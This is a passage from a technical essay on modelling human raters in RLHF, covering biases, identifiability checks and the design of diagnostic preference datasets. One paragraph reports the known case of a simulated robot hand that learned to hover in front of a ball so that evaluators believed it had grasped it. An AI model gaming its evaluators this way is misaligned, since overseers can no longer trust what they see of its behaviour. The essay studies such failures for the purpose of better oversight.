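The formula is also flawed as a rater model because β depends on which answer the rater chose, so the probabilities of the two possible labels needn't add up to 1. If the correct answer is better by 2, the values above give the correct label 88% and the biased label 49%, a total of 137%. The method makes more sense as a way of weighting labels. For a single pair on which biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one, the fitted reward is higher for the correct answer whenever β for correct labels is more than three times β for biased ones. This weighting can work well in training, but because the probabilities needn't add up to 1, a team can't fairly compare the method's log loss with that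 of a proper probability model.

A version that does qualify sets β from the prompt and the two answers before the rater chooses. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) did roughly this in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. They adjusted the Bradley–Terry model for how reliable they expected the feedback to be, and found that the resulting reward put more weight on factual accuracy. Horter and colleagues object that this adjustment also discounts the raters who avoid the trap, whose labels are especially informative. If this model is right, raters should choose less consistently on some kinds of question than on others, even when the reward difference is the same. If most raters choose the worse answer on some pairs, no value of β can explain it and the team needs a bias term.

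### Sensitivity and criterion

Two raters can differ in how well they tell good answers from bad ones, or merely in how good an answer has to be before they approve it. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Suppose that raters mark single answers as acceptable or not. The model assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of quality with normally distributed noise, and that the rater approves it if the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Let $H$ be the share of sound answers the rater approves and $F$ the share of flawed ones. Then

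$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations on the normal curve. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how far apart sound and flawed answers look to the rater. The criterion $c$ is zero for a neutral rater and negative for a lenient one.

One rater approves 84% of sound answers and 16% of flawed ones. Another approves 98% of sound answers and 50% of flawed ones. If half the answers are sound, the first rater is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. A model with a single noise parameter would treat the second rater as less reliable. But both raters distinguish sound answers from flawed ones about equally well ($d'$ is about 2), and the second has a lower threshold for approval ($c$ is about −1). If the team asks the second rater to be stricter, both approval rates should fall while $d'$ stays about the same. A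 rater who can't see the flaws would also approve fewer answers of both kinds when asked to be stricter, without getting better at telling them apart.

In comparisons, the criterion becomes either the position bias $b$ or the difference a rater needs to notice before choosing an answer instead of declaring a tie. The main drawback of this model is that the team needs some answers whose quality it already knows, such as ones with planted errors.

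### What the rater believes about the AI

All the models so far assume that the rater knows what the AI did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball. They gave positive feedback, so the AI learned to hover.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the feedback to what the rater thinks happened. They describe behaviour by a set of features, such as "grasped the ball". Each feature ω has a worth $w_\omega$, a true strength $f_\omega$ and a strength $\hat f_\omega$ that the rater believes it has. The true value of the behaviour is $\sum_\omega w_\omega f_\omega$, but the rater responds to $\sum_\omega w_\omega \hat f_\omega$. Put into the Bradley–Terry rule, this gives

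$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\omega w_\omega\big[\hat f_\omega(A) - \hat f_\omega(B)\big]\Big).$$

The robot example would imply that hovering is good under the standard model, but under this one it implies that grasping is good, which is what the evaluators meant. This model also predicts that a second camera angle will change the labels even though the behaviour is the same, and that a real grasp and a fake one will get the same labels if they look the same on screen. But Lang and Forré's theory assumes that the team knows what the rater believes, and they acknowledge that nobody has even a full list of the features people use. Their work is theoretical, with toy examples.

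Raters also have beliefs about what the AI *can* do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. For a perfect driver the cliff road is better. For a mediocre one it may be fatal, so a rater who overestimates the car will pick the wrong clip. Their model, in simplified form, is

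$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} A^{\text{belief}} - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} A^{\text{belief}}\Big).$$

$A^{\text{belief}}$ is the advantage of an action if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects. It measures how much better the action is than the average for such an agent from the same situation. The regret model is the special case in which the rater expects perfect behaviour.

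Some human evidence supports this theory. When Dandekar and colleagues primed people with different impressions of an agent's abilities, their preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. Teams can use the same manipulation to test the theory against regret and partial return, neither of which predicts that describing the agent as more or less skilled will affect the labels. The effect may also complicate the use of labels that teams already have, since raters' expectations of AI have presumably changed a lot as the systems have improved.

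### Preferences that go in circles

Every model so far gives each answer or clip a single score that determines how it compares with the others. Some preferences don't fit any such score. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity.

A simple check uses log-odds. Write $\ell(A,B)$ for the log-odds of preferring A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is β times the reward difference, so around any loop the terms cancel:

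$$\ell(A,B) + \ell(B,C) + \ell(C,A) = 0.$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can match the log-odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of options, and that raters will generally violate this condition if their attention varies between pairs. The condition can fail even when the preferences have a consistent order. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 84% of the time. If A beats C only 70% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop sum to 0.85 instead of 0. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also distinguishes preferences with a cyclic component from intransitive preferences.

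To represent cycles, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a list of numbers $v$ instead of one score, and sets

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(v_A^{\top} R\, v_B\big),$$

where $R$ is a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, which guarantees that swapping A and B flips the sign. With two numbers per answer, three answers can sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and each then beats the next 70% of the time. With enough numbers per answer, the model can reproduce any pattern of pairwise preferences whatsoever. It will therefore always fit the training labels at least as well as a single score, and only held-out labels can show whether the cycles are real. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, which makes it easier to see how much the cyclic part contributes.

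A few cycles in a dataset are weak evidence that any rater has cyclic preferences. A rater who compares three answers in pairs and chooses at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A Bradley–Terry rater does the same if the answers are equally good. Pooling raters can also create cycles. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A cycle would be convincing evidence if it persisted when the same person judged the same pairs repeatedly, in both orders.

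*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that human judgments do contain such cycles, but the recent measurements are mostly of AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports transitivity violation rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) ruled out sampling noise and order effects and still found significantly intransitive preferences in every language model it tested. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These results are directly relevant when AI models supply the labels. For human raters, a cyclic model is a reasonable rival to include but probably not the first to suspect.

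### Judgments that shift with the rater's state

The last candidate allows the same rater to judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the reward as depending on the rater's state $s$, such as calm or distressed:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A; s) - r(B; s)\big).$$

If a share $f$ of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and that state changes the probability of choosing A by δ, the pooled probability changes by $f\delta$. For example, if $f$ is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47. The fitted reward difference changes by only 0.12, but with a drift penalty of τ = 0.1, a policy that would have given the two answers equally often gives A 77% of the time.

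They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. This preference should show up more strongly in a rater's labels as their exposure to distressing material grows. It should appear mainly on emotional prompts, and it might appear in many raters at once when working conditions change. The hypothesis loses support if the labels are stable over time after the team controls for topic, model version and changes to the instructions.

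Nobody has yet tested whether strain on raters affects a model's emotional style. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and companies hold the records of who rated what and when. The pilot that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would measure emotional style in three public versions of one model, using 200 prompts. It would check whether their measures work, but they acknowledge that it can't show that raters' states caused any difference. A team with its own timestamps and rater identities could test the effect much more directly.

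### Weak rivals, unequal effort and flexible bias terms

A favoured model can win because its rivals are weak. Horter and colleagues compared their method with four fixed values of β and with random values. A fixed β only rescales the reward, so the four fixed-value rivals are nearly equivalent, and neither they nor the random one use any information about which labels are biased. A stronger rival would have used the same AI judge in a simpler way, for example by discarding every label it flagged. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from varying β and how much came from having the judge.

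Unequal fitting effort has the same effect. Horter and colleagues tuned $k$ and θ on validation questions with known correct answers, but the values of β were fixed and so couldn't benefit from those questions. Knox and colleagues were more careful. They tuned the training settings separately for each model, and when partial return failed, they worked out why and collected data to help it. Most teams won't do this much for a model they expect to lose, but they can at least give every candidate the same labels, the same reward network and the same number of tuning runs. It also helps if someone who believes in the rival model tunes it.

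The opposite danger is a rival that is too flexible. Suppose that a team adds a bias term $g$, which can be any function of an answer:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \big[r(A) - r(B)\big] + \big[g(A) - g(B)\big].$$

This is the most general form of the earlier length problem, since the labels depend only on the sum of $r$ and $g$. In the extreme case, $g$ explains every choice and the raters value nothing. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the same problem arises with attention. Without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of rewards, attention levels and default habits produces identical labels.

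The safest bias terms depend on things that can't be part of an answer's quality, such as its position on the screen. Length, tone and formatting are less safe, because people may have good reasons to care about them. Time is a borderline case. If raters come to favour warmer answers after weeks of distressing prompts, strain may have distorted their judgment, but they may also have learned what people in distress need. An AI judge of bias can also mistake an unfamiliar value for an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's choices risks paternalism, and they defend it only for errors that psychologists have studied for a long time. Where it is unclear whether a feature is a value or a bias, a team should keep two rival models, one that treats it as a value and one that treats it as a bias.

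| Rater model | Parameters besides the reward | Pattern that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Random responder | None | Labels bear no relation to the answers |
| Bradley–Terry | β | Log-odds around every loop sum to zero, and order has no effect |
| Lapse rate | λ | The better answer's share levels off below 100% on easy pairs |
| Position bias | $b$ | Swapping the order changes labels, mostly on close pairs |
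| β that varies with the pair | β for each kind of pair | Consistency differs at the same reward difference, but the better answer never falls below 50% |
| Signal detection | $d'$, $c$ | Stricter instructions lower approval of both sound and flawed answers, while $d'$ stays the same |
| Partial return | β | Only rewards inside the clip matter |
| Regret | β | The start and end of a clip matter even when the rewards inside are equal |
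| Belief about what the AI did | Believed strength of each feature | A new view of the same behaviour changes the label |
| Belief about what the AI can do | The behaviour the rater expects | Describing the agent as more or less skilled changes the label |
| Cyclic preferences | Several numbers per answer instead of one | One rater's cycles persist over repeated judgments in both orders |
| Rater's state | Share of labels affected, size of shift | Preferences drift with exposure, mainly on certain topics |

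## What the labels can and cannot identify

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. With unlimited comparisons, a team could learn the exact probability that raters prefer one answer to the other in every pair it shows them. These probabilities identify the reward only if a single reward can produce them across all the rater models the team is willing to consider.

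Many of the tools for checking this come from biology, where modellers infer reaction rates inside a cell from the few substances they can measure. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, separate two kinds of failure. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if it can change without affecting any prediction, because other parameters compensate for it. If $y(\theta)$ stands for the model's predictions (here, the label probabilities), then parameter $\theta_i$ is structurally identifiable when

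$$y(\theta) = y(\theta') \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_i = \theta_i'.$$

The length example fails this test. Raters' choices show a total length effect of 0.5, but any split of that total between value and bias gives the same labels.

A parameter is practically non-identifiable if more data of the same kind would determine its value, but the existing data leave its confidence interval infinite in at least one direction. This depends on the dataset as well as the model, so a rater model's parameters can be identifiable with one set of labels but not with another. The definition is lenient, because a finite interval can still be far too wide to be useful.

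Collecting more labels eventually resolves practical non-identifiability, but resolving structural non-identifiability requires a different type of measurement or an extra assumption.

### Which ambiguities affect the policy

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose that ambiguity about the reward is tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. They apply this criterion to many combinations of data and application, assuming unlimited data and a correct rater model.

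The labels cannot identify a constant added to every reward. If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, raters prefer the first 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Rewards of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because the probability depends only on the difference. The constant doesn't change the policy either, since it raises the value of every answer equally.

In ordinary RLHF, raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their labels determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. This is harmless in training, because the policy only chooses among answers to the prompt it receives. It matters if the team compares rewards across prompts, for instance to find the questions its model answers worst or to keep only training examples that score above some threshold.

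**Changing the scale.** The better answer wins 88% of the time whether β is 2 and the reward gap is 1, or β is 1 and the gap is 2, so the labels determine only the product of β and the gap. Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, compare this kind of problem to a perfectly flat valley, where height measures how badly the model fits. Every point along the valley floor fits equally well, so taking the same measurements more precisely can't show which point is correct.

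The scale of the rewards doesn't affect a policy that simply maximises reward, but it does matter when there is a drift penalty. If τ is 1 and the policy starts by giving two answers equally often, training leads it to give the better answer 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ, so a team that tunes τ by looking at the results can mostly ignore this ambiguity.

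That remedy fails if β differs between kinds of prompts. Suppose raters have a β of 0.5 on medical questions and 2 on jokes, and the team assumes 1 for both. A true gap of 1 then appears as 0.5 in medicine and 2 in jokes, so training gives the same true gap four times as much weight in jokes, and no single τ corrects both.

**Groups that raters never compare.** Suppose that raters compare two short answers with each other and two long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. In each pair, one answer wins 73% of the time. If the short answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the long ones could have rewards of 1 and 0, 11 and 10, or −9 and −10, and all three options would fit the labels equally well. This ambiguity is harmful because a policy that can give all four answers would choose a long one under the second option and a short one under the third. Fang and colleagues explain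 that a separate reward for each answer is identifiable, up to one overall constant, if a chain of comparisons links every answer to every other.

A reward network shares parameters across answers, so it will still produce a score for every answer, even when the labels don't determine that score. The labels can determine the weight on a feature only if the feature differs within some pairs and those differences don't always track differences in the other features. For example, a team that matches every pair on length keeps length bias out of its labels but learns nothing about the value of length. The weight on length then depends on the network's initial weights and training settings, and the policy can still write longer answers.

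Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less about the reward than noisy ones. If the better answer always wins, the labels show which answer is better but not by how much. With noisy raters, the win rate also indicates the size of the gap, and under the Bradley–Terry model a 95% win rate implies a gap about three times as large as a 73% win rate does. Skalse and colleagues stress that this information depends on the exact form of the noise. For example, if the model adds a 10% lapse rate, meaning raters choose at random 10% of the time, the win rate cannot exceed 95%, so a 95% win rate implies an infinite gap.

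**Moving to a new environment.** An ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where the team collected its data can be harmful in another, as with the two rewards on the slippery grid. Suppose an agent's action succeeds half the time and people judge it by its expected result. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as 0 for success and 10 for failure, so the two are indistinguishable. In an environment where the action always succeeds, it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for demonstrations. It should also hold for raters who judge by regret, since regret also depends on expected results. Raters who compare clips by the rewards they contain avoid this problem, because the clips show the actual results.

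### Three raters who give the same labels

These ambiguities exist even when the team knows the rater model, and they are much worse when it has to infer that model too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer of the behaviour sees only the combined result $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

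They write about people acting in an environment, but the argument carries over to labels. In the length example, raters chose A over B 38% of the time, and at least three accounts explain this:

| Rater | Reward | How the rater chooses | Chance of choosing A | Answer with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with noise | Accuracy + 0.5 × length | Tends to pick the higher reward | 38% | B |
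| Anti-rational, with noise | −(Accuracy + 0.5 × length) | Tends to pick the lower reward | 38% | A |
| Built-in behaviour | Zero for every answer | Follows fixed probabilities | 38% | Neither |

The accounts also agree on every other pair, because the anti-rational rater has a negative β and a negative reward in the formula, and the two minus signs cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that when several accounts of a planner and reward fit the behaviour equally well, preferring the simplest doesn't identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A few extra instructions can turn any account that reproduces the behaviour into one where the behaviour is built in and the reward is zero, so the built-in account is never much longer than the shortest one. Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner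 also takes only a few instructions, so the anti-rational account is about as simple as the rational one. Measures of simplicity that also count running time don't solve the problem.

They argue, but do not claim to prove, that the true account is considerably more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias, including details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

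This last step seems weak. Human values and biases are surely complicated, but so is the behaviour they produce, and the true account might still be the shortest way to generate it. Repackaging an account can only show that the degenerate versions are nearly as short. The sign flip is harder to dismiss because, although the rational account might be a few instructions shorter, a margin that small could depend on the programming language.

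Nobody seriously thinks that raters prefer bad answers. Assuming that they choose better answers more often than worse ones would rule out both the anti-rational and the built-in rater. But that assumption wouldn't rule out mixtures, such as a rater who values accuracy and also has a built-in habit of choosing longer answers. This example is the length-bias account, which may well be true.

### What could separate values from biases

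Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a team needs normative assumptions, which can't be derived from behaviour alone, about what people value or what counts as a mistake. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another. In practice, the team has to decide which ones are safe enough to use.

A team can restrict the rater model, for example by assuming that an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its value. Assuming the same about length is less safe, for the reasons given earlier. The plain Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that raters' mistakes favour neither answer, which is wrong if raters have a length bias.

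Another option is to find occasions where the bias is known to be absent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he does. The call fits both explanations, but her behaviour when she can see his cards would show which is right.

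The equivalent for length might be to have raters check every claim in both answers before choosing. Suppose the length effect then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If careful checking removes the whole bias and doesn't change raters' values, length is really worth 0.1 per unit, and A is better than B by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Both conditions are assumptions, since checking might leave some of the bias in place or make raters care more about accuracy than they normally do. Using pairs of equal length would avoid the length bias but wouldn't help, because those pairs contain no information about the value of length.

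Evidence beyond the choices can help with some ambiguities. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times as a sign of how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favourite. Some people are generally faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the labels of a single rater. It assumes that within each group, faster choices reflect larger reward differences. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% of the data.

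Response times add information about the size of reward differences, but they probably can't separate value from bias. A rater who skims may quickly choose the longer answer, and the method would count this as a strong preference. Repeated labels and the option to abstain add information about noise and indifference, but have a similar limitation.

Looking inside the decision process would be more direct. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With human raters, a team would have to tell which brain processes represent values and which represent mistakes, and nobody can do this reliably.

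### Learning the biases from data

An alternative is to let a neural network learn how people turn rewards into behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with 12 simulated demonstrators that moved around small grids with rewards on some squares. The demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, and half of the 12 also chose noisily.

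Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions. All their methods assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One method also assumed that the researchers knew the true reward on some tasks (7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations), so the network could learn the demonstrator's biases from those tasks and apply them to the rest. Another assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

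Each inferred reward's score is the true reward an agent would earn by optimising it, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaged over all demonstrators, the method with known rewards scored 89.5%, and the method that started from an optimal planner scored 86.4%. Networks trained to assume noisy rationality scored 79.7%, and those trained to assume perfect optimality scored 67.0%. The two methods that learned the biases therefore did better on average than the networks that assumed the wrong ones.

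Learning the planner and reward together from scratch, without assuming near-optimality, lowered the score to 2.6%. Although the learned reward was almost worthless, this version was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

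A model that predicted actions poorly also led to a good reward. Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an explicit planning calculation and inferred the optimal demonstrator's reward, which scored 98.1%, against about 87% for the learned planners. The calculation predicted only 25.7% of actions in the new grids, but accuracy is a harsh measure here because several actions are often equally good. They concluded that the errors from using a network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The explicit calculation also scored at least 87% for every demonstrator who was biased but not noisy, but only 8.7% for one who was optimal apart from noise. Some wrong assumptions therefore reduced the score far more than others.

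Networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the 11-point penalty for using one may now be much smaller. A better network would not fix the version that doesn't assume near-optimality, because that version already predicted very well. The most transferable idea for RLHF is probably to include some tasks where the team knows the reward, such as questions with verifiable answers, and learn the raters' biases from those. This assumes that raters have the same biases on questions that nobody can verify.

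### Checks to run before fitting

A team can often detect these problems before it fits anything to the real labels, using its planned pairs and some guessed parameters.

**The rank of the Fisher information matrix.** This matrix measures how sharply the fit would worsen as the parameters move away from their best values. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and write $x_i$ for the list of feature differences in pair $i$ and $p_i$ for the predicted probability that the first answer wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1,

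$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The rank of $I$ is the number of independent combinations of weights that the labels can measure. If it is smaller than the number of weights, at least one combination can change without affecting any prediction. The rank also shows whether the comparisons connect all the answers. With a separate reward for each of six answers, the rank is 5 if the comparisons link all six, and 4 if the answers form two unconnected groups.

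The inverse of the information matrix $I$ gives the approximate variances of the estimates and the correlations between them. A correlation near 1 or −1 means that the labels determine some combination of two parameters well but barely determine their separate values.

Suppose a team wants to estimate the weights that raters give to accuracy and length, and the true weights are 1 and 0.5. The team plans to collect 1,000 labels on pairs of answers from its current model, whose more accurate answers are almost always longer. Across pairs, the differences in accuracy and length between the two answers are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.99.

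The matrix has full rank, so both weights are structurally identifiable. But the labels contain about 100 times as much information about the sum of the weights as about the difference between them. The standard error is 0.10 for the sum and 0.53 for each weight, and the two weight estimates have a correlation of −0.98. The 95% interval for the length weight runs from about −0.55 to 1.55, so the team couldn't tell whether raters favour longer or shorter answers.

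The fitted model would still look good on typical pairs. If one answer is better by 1 on both features, the team can predict its chance of winning to within 79% to 85%. But for the pair in the running example, where A is more accurate by 1 and B is longer by 3, the interval for A's chance of winning is about 1% to 98%. Training may well produce such pairs, because a policy can learn to write longer answers without making them more accurate.

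More labels of the same kind would help slowly, and a few pairs without the correlation would help much more:

| Labels | Standard error of the length weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 with correlation 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 11,000 with correlation 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 with correlation 0.99, plus 100 uncorrelated | 0.16 |
| 1,000 uncorrelated | 0.07 |

If the correlation were exactly 1, the rank would drop to 1, and no number of such labels would separate the weights. Even a perfect estimate of the length weight would not determine how much of it is value and how much is bias.

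**Profile likelihood.** The Fisher matrix describes the fit only near a single point, which can be misleading. To compute a profile, the team fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time and records how well the model fits:

$$\mathrm{PL}(\theta_i) = \min_{\theta_{j \neq i}} \big[-2 \log L(\theta)\big],$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the labels under the model. The approximate 95% confidence interval contains every value whose profile is within 3.84 of the minimum. A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability. A profile that rises on one side but levels off below the threshold on the other indicates the practical kind.

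For example, suppose that an answer has beaten another in all five of their comparisons. The likelihood keeps improving as the reward gap grows, so the best estimate is infinite. The profile still shows that the gap is probably at least 0.76. If the fitting program happens to stop at a gap of 10, the Fisher matrix gives an interval from about −120 to 140, which wrongly suggests that the labels contain no information at all. A sixth comparison that goes the other way would make the profile interval finite, from −0.2 to 4.6. (The 3.84 threshold is only a rough guide with so few labels.)

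Profiles need labels, but simulated labels or labels from a small pilot are enough. *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning* notes that profiles can lead to conclusions similar to those from full Bayesian sampling, usually with less computation.

The team fits the same model perhaps 50 times from different random starting values. If the fits are equally good but their parameters differ, the labels don't determine those parameters. For example, if a model had separate terms for the value of length and length bias, the two terms would add up to about 0.5 in every fit, but the split between them would depend on the fit's starting values.

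Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can hide this. With an equal squared penalty on both terms, every fit would split the effect evenly, 0.25 to value and 0.25 to bias. The result would look stable, and A would come out as the better answer, but only because of the penalty. Wieland and colleagues similarly recommend informative priors only when the modeller has real prior knowledge. Teams should therefore run this check without regularisation, or at least vary its strength.

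In large reward networks, many settings of the weights produce the same scores, so the Fisher matrix will almost always lack full rank. A team can instead check whether the labels determine the reward differences that training will use. Wieland and colleagues describe a version of the profile that fixes a prediction instead of a parameter. A team could retrain the network twice, once forcing it to score answer A above answer B by 1 and once forcing the reverse. If both versions fit the labels about equally well, the labels don't determine which answer is better.

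## Collecting labels that can tell rater models apart

An ordinary preference dataset contains one forced choice per pair of answers, often with no record of who made it. If raters split 70–30 on some kind of pair, everyone may be a little unsure, two camps may firmly disagree, or many raters may not care and click something to reach the next question. Each situation calls for a different rater model, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording and timing data needed to check which explanation is right.

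A team can fill this gap with a small diagnostic subset, which it collects mainly to learn how raters produce labels.

### What each design feature tests

| Design feature | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater judges a pair twice | How much disagreement is noise within one person | Biases the rater applies every time |
| Same pair in swapped order | Position bias | Biases towards features of the answers |
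| Reworded equivalents | Sensitivity to surface wording | Whether the versions really are equivalent |
| Option to abstain | How often raters have no preference | Why they have none |
| Several raters per pair | How evenly people split | Whether the same people would split the same way again |
| Stable rater identifiers | Raters who are careless, strict or changing | Which rater is right |
| Response times | Possibly, how strong a preference is | Whether a fast choice reflects conviction or skimming |

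When raters see a pair again in swapped order, the way they change their minds is more informative than how often they do. If two answers are equally good and the first wins 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of position bias, raters will contradict themselves on 48% of repeats in the same order and 52% of repeats in swapped order. That difference is hard to detect. But on 36% of swapped repeats, the rater picks whichever answer comes first both times, and on only 16% whichever comes second. Without position bias, both figures would be 25%.

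Either the question or the material can be reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair of questions. A question about accuracy and the same question with "and complete" added would not be a valid pair, because the addition introduces a new criterion.

A team worried about length can apply the same idea to the answers by having an editor pad some of them without adding information. Suppose the padding adds 2 units of length, and length has a weight of 0.5 per unit. If length sways raters only because long answers look careful, the padded version should beat the original 73% of the time. If raters value length only for the extra content, the padded version should win no more than half the time. This test can distinguish the two explanations when ordinary comparisons cannot, but only if we assume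 that padding is worthless to readers.

The team needs a stable identifier for each rater to match repeat labels to the originals and to estimate each rater's parameters later. These identifiers can be arbitrary numbers, so the team doesn't need to know who the raters are.

### Noise, disagreement and indifference

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what several of these features identify. They code a label as +1 if the rater picks answer A and −1 if the rater picks B. For a given pair, each rater has a stable average label $m$, so that rater picks A with probability $(1+m)/2$. Each rater also has some probability $a$ of having no preference, in which case a forced choice amounts to flipping a fair coin. Three quantities then describe the population:

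$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The average preference is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is how much raters consistently differ from one another. The non-binary share, α, is how often raters would have declared a tie, abstained or refused if the interface had allowed it.

Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

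$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

An even split between A and B could come from a population in which every rater is equally torn (τ = 0, α = 0), one in which half always choose A and half always choose B (τ = 1, α = 0), or one in which nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). No test that uses only anonymous forced choices can tell these populations apart, however many labels it has.

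Repeated judgments identify τ. A rater who picks A with probability $p$ gives two different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two randomly chosen raters disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ across raters. The gap between these rates, averaged over raters, is twice the variance of $p$, and since $m = 2p - 1$,

$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

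Suppose that different raters disagree 40% of the time and raters disagree with themselves 25% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30. The more popular answer gets 72% of the labels, and raters' personal probabilities of choosing it have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

The non-binary share could still be anything from 0 to 0.5. If it is 0, everyone has a preference but expresses it inconsistently. For instance, 82% of raters could choose A 85% of the time while the other 18% choose B 85% of the time. If it is 0.5, half the raters have no preference and choose A half the time, 47% always choose A, and 3% always choose B. Both populations produce disagreement rates of 40% and 25%. A team might reasonably personalise its model for the first population, but for the second it would do better to stop forcing raters to choose.

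An option to abstain identifies α directly. It doesn't identify τ, so a team that wants all three quantities needs both repeats and abstentions.

Abstentions also help to test the generous assumption that raters with no opinion choose as if flipping a fair coin. If half the raters have no opinion about a pair and choose the longer answer 80% of the time, while the other half split evenly, the longer answer wins 65% of forced choices. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives it a reward advantage of 0.62, which comes entirely from people with no opinion. If the coin were fair, μ would be the same with and without the option to abstain. Here, adding the option would lower μ from 0.30 to 0, which would reveal that raters with no opinion favor the longer answer, as long as the option doesn't change how people judge.

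A non-binary response can mean that the answers are equally good, that they are good in ways the rater can't compare, or that the rater doesn't understand them. A separate button for each meaning would help distinguish them. Raters also differ in how readily they use such options. Among the experts who judged aesthetic quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. A measured α therefore depends partly on each rater's criterion for declaring a tie.

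Persistent disagreement is similarly hard to interpret. It may come from different values or from different readings of the instructions, and it can't be used to detect a bias that all raters share. If all raters favour longer answers to the same degree, the bias moves μ and leaves τ at zero.

### When raters remember their first answer

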